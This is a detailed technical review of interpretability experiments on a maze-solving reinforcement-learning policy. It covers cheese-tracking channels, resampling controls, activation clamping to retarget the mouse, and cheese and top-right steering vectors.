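Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels where any disturbance has an unusually large effect on the policy. As evidence, they compare channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with cheese elsewhere. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06 per cent.

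This could explain why the cheese-tracking channels exceed the control, though a comparison with one other channel is weak evidence. It doesn't explain why they exceed zero. If a channel conveyed only the cheese's position, swapping in values from another maze with the cheese in the same position would change nothing, however influential the channel was. When channel 55 alone is swapped, 58 per cent of its effect remains even though the cheese's position is the same.

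The other reply is that the average treats many tiny changes the same as a few decisive ones. A 13 by 13 maze has 97 open squares, of which 49 are always open and 48 are places where the generator removed a wall to connect them. If the policy completely reversed its move at a single fork and changed nowhere else, $D$ would be 1/97, or about 1 per cent. In a 25 by 25 maze, which has 337 open squares, it would be 0.3 per cent. An average of 1.26 per cent could therefore mean that the policy goes to a different destination or that it changes slightly at every square.

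A reader of the first post proposed giving more weight to squares that the policy visits often. This would help, because a change in a dead end the mouse never enters doesn't affect where it goes. The results at the decision square are consistent with this. A different cheese position caused 3.6 times as many changes there as the same position, compared with 1.4 times on average over all squares. This suggests that the effect of the cheese's position is concentrated where the mouse has a choice, while the other disturbances are spread more widely. However, the two tests use different mazes and measures, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the choice of measure among the things known to change the results of such interventions.

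The maze test does avoid another problem with averages, because it takes absolute differences, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes false explanations that pass because the swaps improve the network's score on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average the same.

### What a better control would look like

A single random choice of eleven channels from the 117 doesn't show how much the results vary between choices. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used 1,000 random draws for a similar question about the language model GPT-2 small. Huang picked the five most influential attention heads (components that move information between words) on half of the data and measured their effect on the other half. None of the 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect. But the evidence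 that the five chosen heads mattered more for the task being studied than for an unrelated one was weak, and it became weaker in a larger run.

The maze study can better assess specificity because it directly compares the same cheese position with a different one. It also didn't select the channels with the largest measured effect on moves, which would have made the test more circular. But it doesn't compare its channels with many other sets that have about the same overall influence and don't appear to track the cheese. That comparison would show whether the gap of 0.38 percentage points between the two conditions is unusual.

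Partial success is common with causal scrubbing. Redwood Research tested explanations of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, and these preserved 72 to 88 per cent of the network's performance, depending on how detailed they were. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that explanations don't fully pass even for networks trained specifically to have simple internal mechanisms. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, thinks the method makes explanations look bad because they really are unimpressive.

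The evidence supports a weaker hypothesis than the one in the diagram. The eleven channels carry the cheese's position, and that position influences the policy through them. They also carry something else that has a measurable effect. It could be the walls near the cheese, the position of the mouse or the colours of the maze, which also vary with the seed. Changing one of these at a time could show which are responsible.

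### Zeroing channel 55, and its negative values

Before the resampling tests, Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero and compared the vector fields in dozens of mazes. The pull toward the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he noticed no other effect on behaviour. He judged this from pictures, and Mini and colleagues give no figures for it. A small effect makes sense if ten other channels still carry the cheese's position.

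Zero lies between this channel's usual values of −0.2 in the background and 0.6 at the cheese, so it is not an extreme value. Zeroing the channel mainly removes the positive values at the cheese, because the next residual block begins with a ReLU that sets negative values to zero before the block's convolutions anyway.

The negative values can still affect the policy, because the residual addition bypasses the ReLU and lets them reach the convolution at the start of the third IMPALA block.

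Two results suggest that the distant negative values have little effect. Mini and colleagues set the whole channel to −0.2 except for one large positive value, and this redirected the mouse about as well as changing only that value. Resampling from a maze with the same cheese position also replaces the distant negative values, which depend on their own surroundings, and it changed behaviour only a little. This argument depends on the resampling result, and the 0.88 per cent change leaves room for some effect. Negative values may matter in other agents. In an agent trained on Heist, a related game with keys and locks, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that regions of strong negative activation mark the places the agent still has to visit.

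### A cheese signal or a corner signal

In the training mazes, a channel that marks the cheese and one that marks the corner region look similar. Redwood Research notes that when two features are highly correlated in the data, its causal scrubbing method will not reveal the error if someone mistakes a detector of one for a detector of the other.

Channel 73 of the last convolutional layer shows how easily a channel can be mislabelled. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked at decision squares where this channel had a high total activation. When the cheese was in the corner region, the path to the cheese led right in 98 per cent of these cases. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path to it led right in only 33 per cent, and in the rest the path to the corner led right. The mouse went right 98 per cent of the time in both groups. Anyone who had tested the channel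 only on mazes like those in training would have labelled it "the cheese is to the right".

The eleven channels pass the check that channel 73 fails. Their positive values follow the cheese throughout the maze, even far from the corner, while the corner stays fixed. They therefore track the position of the cheese in the image, not the position of the corner. There is no evidence that they track the route to the cheese, which would depend on the walls.

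The cheese's color is still a possible confound. If nothing else in the maze is yellow, a detector of yellow patches would pass all of these tests. Distinguishing it from a cheese detector would require mazes with yellow objects that aren't cheese. The tests also don't address whether the signal is best described as a belief about the cheese or as part of a motivation to reach it.

### What a search by eye can miss

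Choosing channels by eye can include some that matter little. For some later experiments, Mini and colleagues used only seven of the eleven, which they call the "effective" channels. They left out channels 7, 42, 44 and 99, although these visibly follow the cheese. Even channels that look alike may do different things. Mini and colleagues found signs that the rest of the network uses channels 42 and 55 differently.

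Failing to find a cheese channel in one layer is weak evidence that the whole network has none. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) also inspected a maze network from Langosco and colleagues by eye. In the first convolutional layer, they found channels that respond to walls, paths and corners, but none that singles out the mouse or the cheese. In a layer of the next block, they found channels that are active near the mouse, but still none for the cheese. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese or might identify it only in deeper layers, and noted that the second possibility would fit with channel 55.

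A channel can also carry the cheese's position without looking like a map of it. The information might be spread thinly over many channels, or encoded as a direction or a distance. In the Heist agent, the same channels responded to all of the targets, at different strengths. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* makes the general point that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real causal structure.

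The random control does little to rule out other channels that track the cheese. If five of the other 117 channels also carried the cheese's position, a random choice of eleven would miss all five about 60 per cent of the time. Moving the real cheese redirects the mouse more reliably than editing all eleven channels does, which is some evidence that other channels track it too.

Moving the cheese is also a poor way to find whatever draws the mouse to the corner. The corner stays fixed, so a channel that marked it would show no movement, and researchers looking for channels that track the cheese would have no reason to select it.

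## Redirecting the policy by setting single activations

If channel 55 carries the cheese's position to the rest of the network, then writing a false position into it should send the mouse somewhere else. Turner suspected this and tested it before recording a prediction, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge in their first post. Changing one activation out of 32,768 often made the mouse walk past the real cheese to an empty square.

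### Clamping one activation

The procedure is short:

1. Choose an open square of the maze as the target.
2. Convert its position to a cell of the 16 by 16 grid, with the same formula as for the cheese.
3. Run the forward pass up to the layer halfway through the network and set channel 55's activation in that cell to +5.5.
4. Finish the forward pass as usual and draw a move from the resulting probabilities.
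5. Do this again at every step of the episode, because a single edited pass affects only one move.

Any real cheese stays in the image, and all eleven cheese-tracking channels, including channel 55, still mark it, so the rest of the network receives two conflicting positions. The mouse nevertheless finds its way through the corridors, and only its destination changes. The conflict could have ruined its navigation, for example if the network used the cheese's position to work out where the top right is.

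The conversion in step 2 is inexact. For example, the board's centre square is in column 12, and the middle of that column maps to 0.64 × 12.5 = 8, the border between cell columns 7 and 8. The middle of its row also maps to a border, so cheese on that square would cover parts of four cells, but the edit marks only one.

### How strong the edit has to be

The value +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal activation at the cheese. Mini and colleagues tried a range of strengths and tuned them by hand on the maze with seed 0. They used this exaggerated value because it was more effective, but they don't report how success varies with strength.

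A value that is too small may not outweigh the real cheese, the pull toward the corner, and ten other channels that show no cheese at the target. A value that is too large is an input the later layers never received in training, and their convolutions spread it to neighbouring cells, where it could obscure information about the walls. A value tuned on one maze may also work less well on others.

### Scoring a route

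To compare edits, Mini and colleagues needed a score for how strongly a policy heads for a given square. If the one shortest path from the start $s_0$ to a target $s_t$ takes $t$ steps and needs the moves $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$, the normalized path probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of those moves:

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

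For a path of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.324 and its fourth root is about 0.75. Without the root, distant squares would always score lower than near ones, since every extra step multiplies in another number below one. (If the target is the starting square itself, the score is the probability of standing still there.)

Small differences in this score compound over a long path. With a score of 0.647, the probability of reaching a target twenty steps away without a wrong move or pause is $0.647^{20}$, or about 0.00017. With a score of 0.695, it is 0.00069, about four times as high.

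A mouse that pauses or steps back can still carry on afterwards, so its chance of eventually arriving is higher than these tiny numbers. In a plain corridor, a mouse that steps forward with probability 0.647 and otherwise steps back would take about seventy moves on average to advance twenty squares, well within the limit of 500.

The score can also be misleadingly high. Suppose a path of 25 steps has one fork where the policy takes the correct branch with probability 0.001, and every other step has probability 0.95. The mouse would almost always go elsewhere, yet the score is 0.72, because the geometric mean spreads the effect of the one unlikely step over all 25. The score measures the policy's general tendency along a route, and counting arrivals as well would show how often the mouse reaches the end.

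### Five ways to send the mouse to a square

Mini and colleagues scored every open square as a target in the mazes from the first 100 seeds. They removed the cheese from each maze to reduce variance, so the edits did not have to overcome its influence on the policy. They give numerical averages for two of the five conditions, both for 13 by 13 mazes, and show the others only in plots.

| Condition | Value set at the target | Average score, 13 by 13 mazes |
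|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | plotted only |
| Channel 55 | +5.5 | 0.647 |
| Seven "effective" channels | +2.3 | plotted only |
| All eleven channels | +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese at the target | none | plotted only |

In the plots, the unedited policy ranks lowest, followed by edits to channel 55, to the seven channels, and to all eleven channels, with real cheese highest. Editing eleven channels instead of one gives only a modest gain, but this is consistent with the cheese signal being spread over several channels. A single channel must be set to nine times its usual value at the cheese, while +1.0 is enough when all eleven are set together.

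Mini and colleagues stress that editing more channels works better even though the single-channel edit uses a larger value. The single edit is larger per channel, but the eleven edits add up to 11 and the single one to 5.5, so the result could partly reflect a larger total change. By Euclidean length, however, the edit to channel 55 is larger, at 5.5 compared with 3.3 for the eleven channels. Scoring both edits over a range of strengths would show whether the number of channels matters in itself.

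### Why real cheese works better

Real cheese redirects the mouse better than any of the edits, even though Mini and colleagues tuned the edits' strengths. If the network used only these eleven channels to locate cheese, a good imitation of the cheese signal in all of them should work about as well as real cheese. They conclude that the network has other, unidentified cheese-seeking mechanisms.

This is probably right, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because the edit may imitate real cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a particular value in each channel and often affects several neighbouring cells, while the edit writes +1.0 into one cell of every channel, whatever that channel's usual value is. Real cheese could be more effective simply because it produces a more natural pattern in the same eleven channels.

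A variant of the resampling test could separate the two explanations. This test would record the eleven channels' activations with cheese on the target square, then insert them into a forward pass on the same maze without cheese, with the mouse in the same position. The eleven channels would then match their activations with real cheese, so if the mouse were still drawn to the target less than it is with real cheese there, the difference would have to come from the other 117 channels.

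Evidence from later in the network doesn't settle the question either. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, whose total activation is high when the path to the cheese leads up, and mentions that other channels in that layer behave similarly. These channels come later in the forward pass, so the network could compute them from the eleven. They would count as a separate source of information only if they still responded to the cheese after someone had removed the cheese's position from the eleven.

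### Where retargeting fails

The mouse is hardest to redirect to squares far from the top-right path, which runs from its start at the bottom left to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score is around 0.9 for targets on the path, drops below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from the nearest square on the path, and then levels off at roughly 0.2. At a score of 0.2, a direct walk of 25 steps has a probability of about 3 in a billion billion.

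Mini and colleagues also took the channel 55 edits that had worked in their showcase examples and applied them to other mazes of the same size. In many cases the mouse still went to the top-right corner, and in some mazes the most probable route did not change.

A low score far from the path doesn't prove that the edit is weaker there. The unedited policy rarely goes to such squares, so an edit has to overcome a much lower starting probability. Mini and colleagues therefore divide the score with the edit by the score without it:

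$$\frac{P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi_{\text{edited}})}{P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi_{\text{unedited}})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the edit made the route more likely. In the plot, the average ratio peaks at about 5 for targets near the path and falls with distance, but it stays above 1 throughout. So the edit helps even with distant targets, and the policy's habits explain some of the failures, but not all of them, because the relative gain also shrinks with distance.

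The ratio can also misrepresent an edit's effect. Where the unedited score is already 0.9, no edit can achieve a ratio above 1.11. Far from the path, the ratio can be high even when the mouse has almost no chance of completing the route. Raising the score from 0.13 to 0.2, for example, gives a ratio of about 1.5. Over 25 steps, this makes the direct walk tens of thousands of times more likely, but its probability is still close to zero.

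It may be fairer to compare the edit with real cheese at the same square than to expect it to work every time. The policy often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner, so an edit that works by imitating cheese should often fail there too. Dividing the edit's score at each square by the score with real cheese there would show how much of the cheese's influence the edit reproduces.

### Small and large mazes

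Mini and colleagues' later measurements on 100 mazes suggest that larger mazes are harder to retarget, since the average score falls with maze size for every edit they plotted. Their first post gave the opposite impression. It showed results for three randomly generated mazes, which were not cherry-picked. One of them was hard to retarget, and the largest seemed easier to control.

Small mazes have high averages mostly because the unedited policy already passes through most of the possible targets, which leaves few squares to redirect it to. A 3 by 3 maze has seven open squares, of which five are always on the top-right path and the other two are at most two steps from it. These high averages are another reason to look at the ratio as well as the score.

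Maze size also complicates the plots of distance, because only large mazes contain squares 25 or 50 steps from the path. The points for long distances therefore come only from large mazes, while those for short distances come from mazes of every size. Part of the apparent effect of distance could be an effect of size, or the reverse. Comparing near and far targets within mazes of a single size would help separate the two effects.

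### Estimates and forecasts

A reader of the first post asked how often an edit could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes. Turner guessed about 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, with around eleven activations changed. He based these off-the-cuff estimates on his impression from using the tool and had not run the statistics.

If the gap between the two corners is real, the network itself must treat them differently, because distance from the top-right path can't explain it. Swapping the horizontal and vertical directions turns one corner into the other and leaves the start and the top-right corner in place. The maze generator treats both directions alike, so on average the two corners are equally far from the path. The first post mentions such an asymmetry in the maze with seed 0, where retargeting worked reliably in the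 top half and less well in the bottom half.

Before publishing any results, TurnTrout asked readers to forecast whether hand-editing a small share of activations could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least 75 per cent of random mazes. One reader gave a 75 per cent chance that this would not be possible, mainly because the threshold seemed far too high, but expected that a channel marking the cheese, if there was one, would be easy to edit. Another reader gave a 7 per cent chance that it would not be possible and a 60 per cent chance that it could be done by editing at most 0.1 per cent of activations.

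The edits are small enough, since one activation is 0.003 per cent of the layer and eleven are 0.034 per cent. But the published scores are averages over squares and don't give the share of mazes in which the mouse reaches its targets, so we can't tell from them which reader was right. The answer would also depend on the range of targets, because the threshold would be much easier to meet with targets near the top-right path than with targets all over the maze.

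### Channels that look alike and act differently

Clamping an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as clamping one in channel 55. Channel 42 also follows the cheese, but clamping it affects the policy only when the target is in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The other signs that channels 42 and 55 differ come from Ulisse Mini's use of integrated gradients. This method estimates how much each activation contributes to an output by adding up the output's sensitivity to that activation as the activations move from a baseline to their actual values.

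In the comments on the first post, Grietzer suggested that each of these channels starts a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under somewhat different conditions. That would explain how several channels can carry the same position without being interchangeable. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has traced these computations through the rest of the network, and Mini and colleagues say they don't know how to use channel 42 reliably.

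Channel 42 is also one of the four channels left out of the "effective" seven. Editing all eleven channels, including these four, gave a slightly higher average score than editing only the seven. The four may help with some targets even if they look weak on their own. But the two edits used different strengths, +1.0 and +2.3, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra channels contributed.

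## Making the policy ignore the cheese by subtracting a difference of activations

The first edit to the network that Mini and colleagues tried, which Turner suggested, made the mouse ignore cheese that was in the maze. This is roughly the opposite of clamping, which can send the mouse to a square that has no cheese.

The edit uses a steering vector, a difference between the activations of two forward passes that one adds to or subtracts from later passes.

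### Computing the cheese vector

The cheese vector is the difference between a layer's activations on two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, both with the mouse on its starting square. The layer is halfway through the network and has 32,768 activations, and the vector is the activations with the cheese minus those without it. On every later forward pass in that maze, the intervention subtracts this fixed vector from the same layer's activations and lets the pass finish as usual.

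Mini and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary layer that has two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Suppose the mouse later stands in the top-right corner, where the activations would normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the network computes its move from those numbers.

In symbols, let $A(m,c,a)$ be the activations for maze layout $m$, cheese position $c$ and mouse position $a$. Let $s$ be the starting square and $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese. The cheese vector and the edited activations are then

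$$v=A(m,c,s)-A(m,\varnothing,s), \qquad A'(m,c,a)=A(m,c,a)+\alpha v.$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha=+1$ adds it. Mini and colleagues looked for better values of $\alpha$ but found none that made an appreciable difference.

### Why this differs from deleting the cheese

The formula looks as if it should simply cancel out and leave the activations of a maze without cheese. That is exactly what happens when the mouse is on its starting square. But the vector comes from that one position, and the edit uses it at all the others. For a mouse at $a$, the edited activations differ from those of the cheese-free maze by

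$$\big[A(m,c,a)-A(m,\varnothing,a)\big]-\big[A(m,c,s)-A(m,\varnothing,s)\big].$$

This is how much the cheese's contribution changes when the mouse moves from $s$ to $a$. In the two-number example, the edit matches deleting the cheese only if the activations without cheese would also be (−1, −1) with the mouse in the corner.

Mini and colleagues give this as their reason for not regarding the result as trivial. The reason is good when the mouse is near the cheese but weaker when it is farther away. The mouse presumably affects a block of cells about as large as the cheese does, at most 10 by 10 in each channel. The difference above can be nonzero only in cells that both the mouse and the cheese affect. Their blocks cannot overlap if the centres are at least ten cells apart, which is about sixteen maze squares. So if the cheese is at least that far, horizontally or vertically, from both the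 start and the mouse, subtracting the vector is the same as deleting the cheese. In a 13 by 13 maze the mouse is never that far from the cheese, so subtracting the vector and deleting the cheese can differ wherever the mouse is, except at the start.

A reader of the first post pointed out that subtracting the difference between the two images themselves would erase the cheese from the picture, and expected the edit to work at every layer up to the point where the network starts planning its moves. In a follow-up post, Turner says the team tried all the available layers and chose the one that seemed interesting. He recalled in a comment that the vector didn't really work at other layers, but he hadn't checked recently. A failure at the earliest layers would be puzzling, because each activation there depends on an even smaller patch of the image, so the subtraction should come even closer to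 erasing the cheese. Measuring the effect at each layer would show whether he is right.

### The effect at the decision square

In the mazes with seeds 0 to 99, Mini and colleagues measured the probability that the policy moves towards the cheese at the decision square. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the top-right corner rose substantially, and the probability of standing still or turning back hardly changed. The probability of moving towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, seed 16, and by just 0.005.

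Subtracting the cheese vector has a much larger effect than zeroing channel 55, which only slightly weakened the pull toward the cheese. The vector can change all 128 channels, so it also removes traces of the cheese from channels that nobody picked out by eye. Subtracting only its entries in the eleven cheese-tracking channels would show how much of the effect depends on them. Turner guessed that combining the cheese vector with clamping might redirect the mouse more often. This seems plausible because the real cheese would then compete less with the false position.

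A probability of 0.03 doesn't show that the edited policy acts as if there were no cheese. If the unedited policy would take the same branch with probability 0.1 when the cheese was removed, then the edit would be making the mouse avoid the cheese. The results for the 100 mazes compare the edited and unedited policies with the cheese present, so they don't show whether the edit makes the policy ignore the cheese or avoid it.

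### Adding random numbers instead

Any large disturbance might stop the mouse from getting to the cheese, so Mini and colleagues also tried adding random numbers, similar in magnitude to the entries of the cheese vector, to the same layer. This broke the policy, and the arrows in the vector field they show became small and pointed in scattered directions. When the cheese vector is subtracted instead, the mouse still navigates towards the top right.

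This control may be too harsh. At least 61 per cent of the cheese vector's entries are exactly zero, because they belong to cells that the cheese can't affect. If the random numbers filled the whole layer, they also disturbed information about walls far from the cheese, which the cheese vector doesn't change. A fairer control would keep the vector's values in the same cells but shuffle them between channels.

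Another result partly fills this gap. Mini and colleagues applied the cheese vector from seed 0 in the small maze with seed 3, and it had no effect. Since the vector does work in the seed 0 maze, its size alone can't explain its effect there. One pair of mazes is little evidence, but this comparison at least uses a vector with a realistic structure.

### Why adding the vector does almost nothing

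Adding the vector with $\alpha=+1$ barely changed the probabilities at the decision square. The researchers had at first thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

This could be partly because a median of 0.81 leaves little room for an increase. But in some mazes the unedited policy mostly ignores the cheese, so the probability had plenty of room to rise.

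Grietzer suggested that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one particular place in the image. Subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it strengthens a signal that is already clear. In channel 55, for example, the activation is usually about 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, so the vector's entry at the cheese is probably about 0.8. Subtracting the vector returns the activation there to −0.2, while adding it gives 1.4, which still marks the same square.

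If Grietzer is right, a faint signal is probably not why the policy ignores cheese far from the corner, because strengthening the signal doesn't help. The later layers may instead give less weight to cheese there.

The asymmetry does not hold in every network, however. Turner found that in network 6, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the maze with seed 0.

### Does the vector hide the cheese?

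Transfer between mazes is a better test of this hypothesis than the failure of addition, which helped to suggest it and so isn't independent evidence. If the vector hides cheese at one position in the image, it should work in any maze with cheese at that position and fail in mazes with cheese elsewhere. If it instead captures a general motivation to seek cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is.

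The mazes with seeds 0 and 795 have different walls and colours, but the cheese is at the same position in both images. Mini and colleagues found that the vector from seed 0 also makes the policy ignore the cheese in seed 795. But the unedited policy is only weakly attracted to the cheese in that maze, so the vector had little attraction to remove. They also found that a vector often transfers if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Two squares are only about 1.3 cells in this layer, so the activation patterns for the two positions would largely overlap. They describe these results as qualitative and give no success rates.

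They also compared the edited policy with an unedited policy in the same maze without cheese. The two behaved practically identically in the mazes with seeds 0 and 12, but not in the maze with seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does.

The match in seeds 0 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two policies have to agree when the mouse and its starting square are both far enough from the cheese, no matter how the rest of the network uses the cheese's position. The comparison is informative only for squares closer to the cheese.

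The same reasoning may explain seed 7. That maze is U-shaped, as all 3 by 3 mazes are, so it may be 3 by 3. If it is, the mouse is never more than two squares from the cheese horizontally or vertically, and the cheese's contribution to the activations could change with every step. A vector computed at the start would then be slightly wrong at every other position. Comparing the mismatch in small and large mazes would test this explanation.

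Transfer to seed 795 is more informative because the vector comes from a maze with different walls around the cheese, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that the vector will work there. The result also fits the resampling tests at the decision square.

### The other fourteen networks

All of this concerns network 5, the first one the team loaded. Turner then tried the same technique on the other fourteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had avoided looking at results from them and, before trying it, recorded a forecast of an 80 per cent chance that the technique would obviously work in at least seven. By "work" he meant roughly that, in a maze where the agent goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector substantially reduces the number of arrows pointing to the cheese.

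He turned out to be too pessimistic:

- For $n=1$ the technique works only vacuously. This network never goes out of its way for cheese, so there is no cheese-seeking to remove.
- For $n=2$ the result is somewhat ambiguous, because the network rarely moves towards the cheese. Turner had to use seed 16 as his example, since this network doesn't go to the cheese in seed 0, and the edit had an effect on only one square, right next to the cheese.
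- For the other twelve networks it works. The result for $n=14$ is less clean, and Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might suit that network better.

The forecast makes it harder to dismiss the result as a fluke of one network. But Turner's criterion is lenient, because random noise could also meet it by making the policy incoherent, which would leave fewer arrows pointing to the cheese. He judged the outcomes by eye from vector fields and did not report figures for each network. The networks also share one architecture and one training algorithm, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of agent.

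Subtracting the cheese vector works even for $n=15$, where training placed cheese across a much larger part of the maze. It therefore interferes with cheese-seeking even when the agent hasn't misgeneralized into a strong bias toward the corner, as one would expect if the subtraction hides the cheese.

### Checks before relying on such an edit

Someone who wants to use an edit like this should first compare it with many random vectors of the same length, confined to the same cells. Testing one random vector can show that noise can break the policy, but it takes many to estimate how often noise would reduce cheese-seeking as much as the real vector does.

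The comparison with deleting the cheese also needs to be quantified. One could calculate the total variation distance between the edited policy and the policy in the cheese-free maze, averaged over all open squares, and divide it by the same distance for the unedited policy. A ratio of 0 would mean that the edit has exactly the same effect as deleting the cheese, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it brings the policy no closer to the cheese-free one. Calculating this ratio for all 100 mazes would show whether seed 7 is an exception.

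Transfer needs to be checked maze by maze, because an average can hide cases where the edit backfires. In language models, a common type of steering vector shifted behaviour in the wrong direction on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs, according to work by Tan and colleagues cited in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to the models favouring certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question. The cheese vector did far better at the decision squares of its own mazes, where the only noticeable change in the wrong direction was 0.005. Those results don't test transfer, because each maze supplied its own vector.

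Finally, the mouse should still be able to navigate. The stable probability of standing still or turning back is encouraging, but it was measured at only one square per maze. A fuller test would count how often the edited policy reaches the top-right corner within 500 steps, compared with the unedited policy in the same maze without cheese. Another test would be to subtract the vector in a maze without cheese. If the subtraction only hides cheese, the mouse should behave as before, and any change would be a side effect.

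## Finding the pull toward the corner inside the network

Nobody has reported channels that mark the corner the way the eleven cheese-tracking channels mark the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe their circuits as corresponding to only one of the policy's goals, the cheese. The evidence about the corner is indirect and comes from a steering vector that strengthens the pull toward it, and from channels near the end of the network that push the mouse up or to the right.

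### Opening a path to the corner

Smaller mazes are surrounded by padding, so their top-right square is some way from the board's top-right corner. Grietzer noticed that the policy heads for the top right more strongly when the mouse can get closer to the board's corner.

Turner built the top-right vector from this observation. A sceptical colleague had told him that if steering vectors worked as well as he hoped, the maze network should have more than one. Turner had already failed to find a second. He thought for five minutes, and his first idea worked, though he had given it only a 30 per cent chance.

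The vector is the difference between the network's activations with and without an open corridor from the maze to the extreme top-right corner of the board. Both sets of activations come from the same layer as the cheese vector, with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese left in place. An isolated open square in the corner isn't enough, because the mouse must be able to reach it. The procedure would give a vector of zeros for a 25 by 25 maze, because that maze already reaches the corner.

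If $m$ is the original maze, $m'$ the maze with the corridor, and the other symbols are as for the cheese vector, then

$$u=A(m',c,s)-A(m,c,s), \qquad A'(m,c,a)=A(m,c,a)+\beta u.$$

The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the two mazes and leaves the cheese out of $m'$. Turner's post and the paper's caption for the two mazes both use the order given here. The printed formula equals $-u$ plus a cheese vector for $m'$, so anyone who added it would be subtracting the top-right vector and adding a cheese vector. Each of these does almost nothing by itself, so the attempt would probably look like a failed replication.

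### What adding the vector does

In the maze with seed 0, the unedited mouse stops well short of the top-right corner, but adding the vector at strength 1 takes it all the way there. The vector has a similar effect in the mazes with seeds 2 and 22, but changes nothing in the 3 by 3 maze with seed 1. Turner found that the vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes.

Mini and colleagues also tested the vector at decision squares in 100 mazes. Adding it made the first move towards the corner more probable, but subtracting it did not make that move less probable. They show the size of the increase only in a plot.

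Turner varied the strength in the maze with seed 0:

| Strength $\beta$ | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the right-most column |
| 10 | Mostly unchanged, but more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left everywhere |

The unedited mouse reaches the right-hand side anyway, so the edit has to act in the right-most column. The vector has roughly the same effect there at strengths from 1 to 10, which agrees with Mini and colleagues' finding that tuning the strength made no appreciable difference. At strength 20, the mouse turns away from the corner. Activations that large probably never occurred in training, so we have no reason to expect the later layers to treat them as a stronger version of the same signal.

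### Adding one vector and subtracting the other

Turner also combined the two steering vectors in one forward pass, subtracting the cheese vector $v$ and adding the top-right vector $u$, so the layer's activations $A$ became $A-v+u$. In the example Mini and colleagues show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. They had thought the two edits might interfere with each other, but Turner describes the effects as roughly additive.

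Activations add up by definition, but behaviour need not, because the later layers are nonlinear. A reader of Turner's post proposed a way to measure this. Let $f(\alpha,\beta)$ be the change in the policy when one adds the cheese vector with strength $\alpha$ and the top-right vector with strength $\beta$. The effects are additive where

$$f(\alpha,\beta)=f(\alpha,0)+f(0,\beta).$$

Nobody has published this comparison over a range of strengths.

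Turner's combination is also an easy test of whether the two vectors interfere, because both edits favour the corner over the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector alone had already cut the median probability of moving towards the cheese to 0.03, so adding the top-right vector can change little at a decision square. It has a separate effect only later on the route, where it stops the mouse from settling short of the corner. The vectors may also avoid interfering because they change different cells, one around the cheese and the other around the corridor. A harder test would add the top-right vector while clamping a false cheese signal at the bottom right, so that the edits compete.

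### A stronger goal or a false corridor?

Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the policy tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that the vector raises this priority. Turner thinks it reasonable to say that the vector makes the network "want" the corner more, if wanting something means only that the thing steers the policy in some contexts. He says he could change his mind. A reader of his post suggested instead that the vector changes what the network perceives, so that the network responds as if a path to the extreme corner were open, without wanting the corner any more than before.

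The vector's success in its own maze doesn't show which of these is correct. With the mouse on the starting square, adding $u$ at strength 1 gives exactly the activations of the maze with the corridor, so the edited network must behave as if the corridor were there. When the mouse is on another square, the two sets of activations can differ only in cells that both the mouse and the corridor affect. Grietzer's observation about real corridors therefore predicts much of the result.

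Subtraction is more informative. The unedited policy often goes to the corner, so if the vector carried a priority, there would be plenty of it to take away. If it carries a perceived corridor, subtracting it from a maze without one removes something that isn't there. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that some activation is 0.6 where a path is open and −0.2 where there is wall. The vector's entry would be 0.8. Adding it to the wall gives 0.6, which looks like a path. Subtracting it gives −1.0, and the ReLU at the start of the next residual block turns both −0.2 and −1.0 into zero. (This ignores the small influence that negative values may have through the residual addition.)

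This explanation would fail if the layer also held a value computed from the path, such as how attractive the top right is, because subtracting that value should still weaken the pull. Subtracting the vector in the maze that has the corridor could test the explanation. At the starting square, this restores the original activations by definition, so only the other squares can provide evidence.

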